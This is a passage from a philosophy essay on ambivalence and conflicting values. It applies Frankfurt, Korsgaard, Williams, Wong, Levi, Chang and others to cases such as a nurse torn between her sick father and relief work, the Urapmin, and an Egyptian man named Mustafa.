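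Mustafa's conflict is more like Mei's than the conflict over hashish is. Toughness is more than a temptation for him because he needs it to earn a living, and he criticises his younger self from the point of view of someone who has learned it. The young men's behaviour after Ramadan is harder to classify. Landorf complains that Schielke doesn't examine how these experiences relate to masculinity. If some of the men were trying to live up to an idea of manhood, they had a conflict of values, though this made no difference to the women they harassed.

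In another episode, concerning filial duty, Mustafa wanted to marry a divorced woman but gave way when his mother objected. Schielke took this to show that Mustafa had no real choice, whereas Fadil and Fernando took it to show a commitment to his family, though his behaviour would have looked the same in either case.

Schielke says that people's lives never fit within a single tradition. He also thinks the Islamic revivalists' wish for purity turned ambivalence that people could live with into contradictions they had to resolve. If he is right, demanding coherence can create some of the division it is meant to remove.

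### Frankfurt on wholeheartedness

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that ambivalence was a disease of the will. His argument starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. In a 1971 paper he described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The addict is in conflict but not ambivalent, because he sides with the second desire, and the craving then counts as a force acting on him rather than as a desire he endorses.

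In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt counts a person as ambivalent only if their opposing tendencies both belong fully to their will and are opposed in themselves rather than because of circumstances. An ambivalent person can't be satisfied with any choice, since every choice goes against part of what they stand for. Wholeheartedness is the opposite of ambivalence, and it doesn't require peace of mind. An addict who is firmly against the drug is wholehearted, however badly he craves it.

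By this definition Mei isn't ambivalent. Caring for her father and caring for strangers conflict only because the relief post is far away, and she can be wholehearted about both. She has to give something up, but no part of her is against her father or the patients. Anyone who cares about more than one thing will sometimes be in her position, and Frankfurt didn't think people should care about only one thing.

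The Urapmin do seem to fit the definition, because they value the kind of will that their religion forbids. Their anxiety supports Frankfurt's claim that ambivalence is painful, but it doesn't show that ambivalence damages their agency, since they have founded villages, arranged marriages and run a church without outside help. On Fadil and Fernando's original reading, Mustafa would be wholehearted, as a pious man whose laxity is a lapse. On Schielke's later reading, he judges his life by two standards and doesn't fully side with either, but he holds down a job and can describe his situation very clearly.

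Frankfurt also discussed Agamemnon. He held that a man forced to betray either his daughter or his army is forced to betray himself, and that in a sense the person he had been no longer exists. Williams's account seems truer to how people survive such choices. His Agamemnon lies awake because he is certain of what he has done, and he can do so only if he is still the man who loved his daughter.

### Korsgaard on acting as a whole

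Christine Korsgaard's argument, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), is about action rather than satisfaction. It goes roughly as follows:

1. An act is mine only if I do it as a whole, and not just because some impulse in me wins.
2. So when my impulses conflict, I need a way of deciding that I can regard as my own, which means a principle.
3. A principle applies to more than the present moment. If I were ready to drop it whenever another impulse came along, I would only be following impulses.
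4. So to act at all, I need principles that I am prepared to apply to other cases of the same kind.

Her example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees an interesting title in a bookshop window and goes in, meets a friend before he finds the book, and agrees to a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer and is in too much pain to study. Each step makes sense to him, but by the end he has done almost nothing he set out to do.

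This is a good argument against a life like Jeremy's evening, but it doesn't show that a person needs a single value. Korsgaard borrows Plato's comparison of a person to a city, which needs a constitution so that its citizens can decide things together. But a city with a constitution can still contain parties that disagree about everything else. If Mei adopted the rule that she never lies and otherwise puts her father first, she would have a constitution even though her values came from three traditions.

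The Urapmin have no such rule for deciding between relationships and a peaceful heart. But unlike Jeremy, the man who gives his sister a gift, knowing that his wife's relatives will resent it, and confesses on Sunday knows what he is doing and why, finishes it, and takes responsibility for it afterwards. Korsgaard could say that he has a principle for each act and lacks only a connection between them. In that case, her argument doesn't establish a need for unity over a whole life, but only for enough order to carry out one's plans. People can have that order without deciding once and for all which of their values comes first.

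### Williams on integrity

Williams's discussion of integrity in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) seems at first to support Frankfurt. Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with small children, who can get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to someone who will do the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell him to take it, because the research would go slightly more slowly and his family would have an income.

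Williams thought this answer overlooked that George's opposition to such weapons is one of the commitments his life is built around. If he has to drop it whenever other people's actions change the totals, his own convictions no longer explain what he does. Adding his distress to the calculation doesn't help, since he is distressed only because he thinks the work is wrong.

The objection also applies to a weighted sum. In Mei's table, filial duty and total benefit are only two numbers, and she goes abroad if the second is large enough. If looking after her father is one of the commitments that make her life hers, she may reasonably refuse to reconsider it whenever a slightly better relief post opens. Williams didn't conclude that such commitments always take priority. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought he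 probably should.

However, a person can be loyal to their deepest commitments without being unified. Williams wrote elsewhere that most people have a network of such projects rather than one. Integrity requires George to refuse, but it doesn't settle what someone should do when two of those projects conflict, as they did for Sartre's student. It also doesn't require the commitments to be good. An Urapmin leader who gives up village politics for the sake of his soul is loyal to something central to his life, and so is his brother who stays in politics.

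We can still use it to ask why Mustafa gave way to his mother. If he did so because her wishes were part of what he cared about, he lost a marriage but kept his integrity. If he was only afraid of a scene, he may have lost his integrity as well.

### In defence of ambivalence

David Wong gives ambivalence a positive role in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He says we experience moral ambivalence when we understand another moral position well enough that we are no longer sure ours is the only right one. He thinks this is common because moralities tend to share many values but differ over priorities. A person who puts individual rights first can usually see why others value a close community, and vice versa.

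Wong argues that more than one morality is true, though not that every morality is acceptable, since a morality has to help people cooperate and live worthwhile lives. He also thinks people who recognise this should value accommodation, or staying on good terms with those whose moral views they can't share. An Urapmin villager who felt drawn to both standards would have reason to be kinder to the neighbour who withdraws from marriage negotiations and to the one who pushes too hard.

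Ambivalent people can still stand up for things, because it is possible to act firmly on one priority while admitting that a reasonable person could have another. Mei can refuse to leave her father and still think well of a colleague who left hers, but she can't say that the colleague made a mistake anyone should have seen.

Cheshire Calhoun's essay "Standing for Something" (1995) goes further and argues that resolving ambivalence can be a loss of integrity. Her example is the philosopher María Lugones, who wrote about being both Latina and a lesbian. Lugones found that her Hispanic community had no place for lesbians and the US lesbian community had little place for her Hispanic culture. She could have become wholehearted by siding with one community, but she would then have accepted its low opinion of the other half of her life. Frankfurt could reply that she was wholeheartedly committed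 to both communities and opposed only to their prejudices. That may be right, but she still had to live by two sets of standards that both communities considered incompatible.

Hili Razinsky, in *Ambivalence* (2017), questions the idea that ambivalence divides a person. If a father wants his daughter to leave home and his wife wants her to stay, they disagree, but neither is ambivalent. The father is ambivalent only if he has both wishes himself and holds them as opposed to each other. So ambivalence requires a single person who holds both attitudes together. It can also show in a single action, as when he carries her boxes to the car but keeps finding reasons to go back for another box.

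Mustafa's drawing fits this well. He drew both lines as parts of one life, and the second curves only in relation to the straight one. If he had been living two separate lives, he would have drawn two unrelated lines.

Frankfurt could accept all this and still ask whether an ambivalent person stands for anything. Razinsky shows only that such a person is still one subject, and that was true even of the professor who went round in circles with the dean. The cases of the Urapmin and Mustafa suggest that people can stand for two things at once, and that how painful this is depends on what the two things are. Mustafa's faith allows for someone who falls short and keeps trying, whereas the Urapmin hear in church at least three times a week that they could lose their souls over each failure.

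### Choosing before the conflict is settled

If people can live with unresolved conflicts, they need a way to choose before resolving them. Isaac Levi developed one in *Hard Choices* (1986). He rejected the assumption that a rational agent must settle every conflict before acting, since there is often no time. He thought the agent should instead consider all the rankings of her options that she hasn't ruled out, including those given by every weighted mixture of her values, and choose an option that ranks best on at least one of them.

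Levi's rule is stricter than the unanimity rule. Suppose Mei could use the false certificate to spend six months at home and then six abroad, and that, because of travel and interruptions, this plan would score 4 for filial duty, 1 for honesty and 6 for total benefit. The unanimity rule permits the plan because it beats each of H, K and R on at least one value. But the averages of H's and R's scores are 5, 2 and 7, which are higher on every value. So whatever weights Mei uses, either H or R has a higher total than the plan, and Levi's rule excludes it.

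So Levi gives Mei a reason to avoid some compromises without telling her whether to commit fully to her father or to her patients. That reason holds only if the scores reflect everything she cares about. If she cares about not completely abandoning either her father or her patients, the scores should include that, and dividing the year might then remain an option.

When several options pass this test, Levi lets the agent turn to a secondary standard, such as avoiding the worst result. Resigning openly, which scores 7, 4 and 4, passes because it narrowly beats the other options when the weights are 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36. Its lowest score is 4, whereas H, K and R each have at least one score of 0. Mei could therefore resign openly because doing so doesn't badly neglect any of her values. She wouldn't be claiming that it was the best option overall or settling how much each value weighs.

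Levi thought of conflict as a kind of suspended judgement. Someone torn between two ways of evaluating should treat neither as settled, and should keep inquiring after choosing if there is anything to learn. That is reasonable advice for Mei, but harder for an Urapmin Christian to follow. Believing that anger is a sin is part of the faith, so suspending judgement about it would already mean giving up some of that faith.

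Chang thinks that when Mei's reasons leave H and R on a par, she can give herself a new reason for one of them by committing to it. The commitment can't make a bad option good, because it creates a reason only when her other reasons don't settle the choice. But if Mei commits to being the daughter who stayed, her father's need counts for more in her later choices than it would for someone who hadn't made that commitment. Chang contrasts this with drifting, in which a person ends up with a life because it was easier or because other people expected it.

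The difference would show if someone then offered Mei a slightly better relief post. Under Thornley's policy, she would consider which options she had already turned down. On Chang's view, she has a reason to stay that she can give to anyone who asks, and it may outweigh the improvement.

If Mei can create a reason on Monday by deciding to have it, she can presumably cancel it on Tuesday, and a reason she can cancel whenever it becomes inconvenient doesn't seem to bind her. The best reply is that many ordinary reasons depend on our continuing to care about something. A person who takes up the cello has reasons to practise that would disappear if they gave it up, and we don't usually think of those reasons as fake. But this doesn't settle whether the commitment creates the reasons or whether they come from what is good about playing the cello.

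Commitment also has practical limits. An Urapmin man could commit himself to a peaceful heart and stay out of every negotiation, but he would still depend on relatives for land and help. Robbins sees only three ways out of the conflict: abandoning Christianity, finding a reading of it that values relationships, or organising society around individuals, the last of which one person can't do alone.

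### Treating like cases differently

If Mei may choose either H or R, she may also choose H this year and R in an exactly similar situation next year. Even though her choices differ, she meets Korsgaard's requirement that principles apply to other cases of the same kind, because she applies the principle "when neither is better, either is permissible" both times.

Her choice is arbitrary in that nothing explains why she nursed her father this year rather than next, but she had a good reason each time. In practice, the second situation would seldom be exactly like the first. If she spent last year at home, she may feel that it is now the turn of the people she didn't help, which makes the two choices parts of one plan.

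Two people may also differ without either being wrong. In Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, Captain Vere has to judge Billy, a sailor who has struck and killed an officer. Vere thinks Billy is innocent before God, but he believes naval law leaves him no choice and has him hanged. The philosopher Peter Winch wrote in 1965 that he could not have condemned Billy, but did not think Vere had acted wrongly. Winch argued that when people decide what they must do in such a situation, they partly find out something about themselves. Many philosophers have resisted this, since it seems odd that a man's life should depend on which officer happens to be in command.

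The worry about Billy is about fairness to him. Arbitrary choices are much less acceptable when the people affected have a claim to equal treatment. Ronald Dworkin imagined a law that allowed abortion only to women born in odd-numbered years, as a compromise between two moral views. Each side might prefer this to total defeat, but almost everyone would find it outrageous. If Mei managed the clinic and two nurses asked for leave to care for sick parents, she couldn't grant it to one and refuse the other just because her values left both answers open. She would have to find a rule, or at least a lottery they both accepted.

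### Keeping values apart

Many people avoid choosing between their values by applying each one in a different setting. Robbins argues in *Monism, pluralism and the structure of value relations* that every society has some values ranked in a settled order and some that aren't, and assigning values to different settings is a common way to settle the order. Western parents, for example, try to treat their children equally but accept large inequalities at work.

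Other communities separate their values by assigning them to different people or different kinds of speech. Robbins cites Laidlaw's research on the Jains of Jaipur, whose ideal of non-violence is so strict that only monks and nuns can fully practise it. Lay Jains work as merchants, honour the monks and nuns, and take on parts of their discipline in ritual. Fadil and Fernando cite Lila Abu-Lughod's work on Egyptian Bedouins, who recite poems about feelings of weakness that their code of honour doesn't let them express in conversation.

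One way to tell coherence from avoiding the conflict here is to ask whether both values allow the boundary. Jainism has a lesser set of vows for laypeople, so a merchant who keeps them isn't evading his religion. Fasting only in Ramadan also passes, because Islam assigns the fast to that month. Giving up hashish only in Ramadan doesn't, because the rule against intoxicants holds all year. Fadil and Fernando point out that some Egyptians think Ramadan should make people better for the whole year, so those who use it as a licence for the other months can't claim that their religion supports this.

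Schielke's villagers may still get something from the month besides a licence to be less strict afterwards. Robbins (2015), in *Ritual, value, and example*, suggests that rituals let people see a single value fully realised, which rarely happens in daily life because most acts serve several values at once. A man who has lived strictly for thirty days knows what strict living is like, and he can tell how far he has since departed from it.

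Keeping parts of one's life separate becomes evasion when it keeps out facts that matter. In a 1999 lecture MacIntyre described a man he called J, who scheduled trains. His superiors had taught him that what the trains carried was none of his business. During the war they carried munitions, and then Jews on their way to extermination camps. J said afterwards that he hadn't known. MacIntyre argued that J was still responsible, because he had helped to keep his life in compartments where nobody would ask him what the trains carried.

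Mei can reasonably keep some parts of her life separate. She needn't think about relief work while feeding her father, or tell her patients about his illness. But the false certificate would start as an act of care at home and end up in the files of a clinic where people rely on the records, so she can't treat it as only a family matter or only a work matter.
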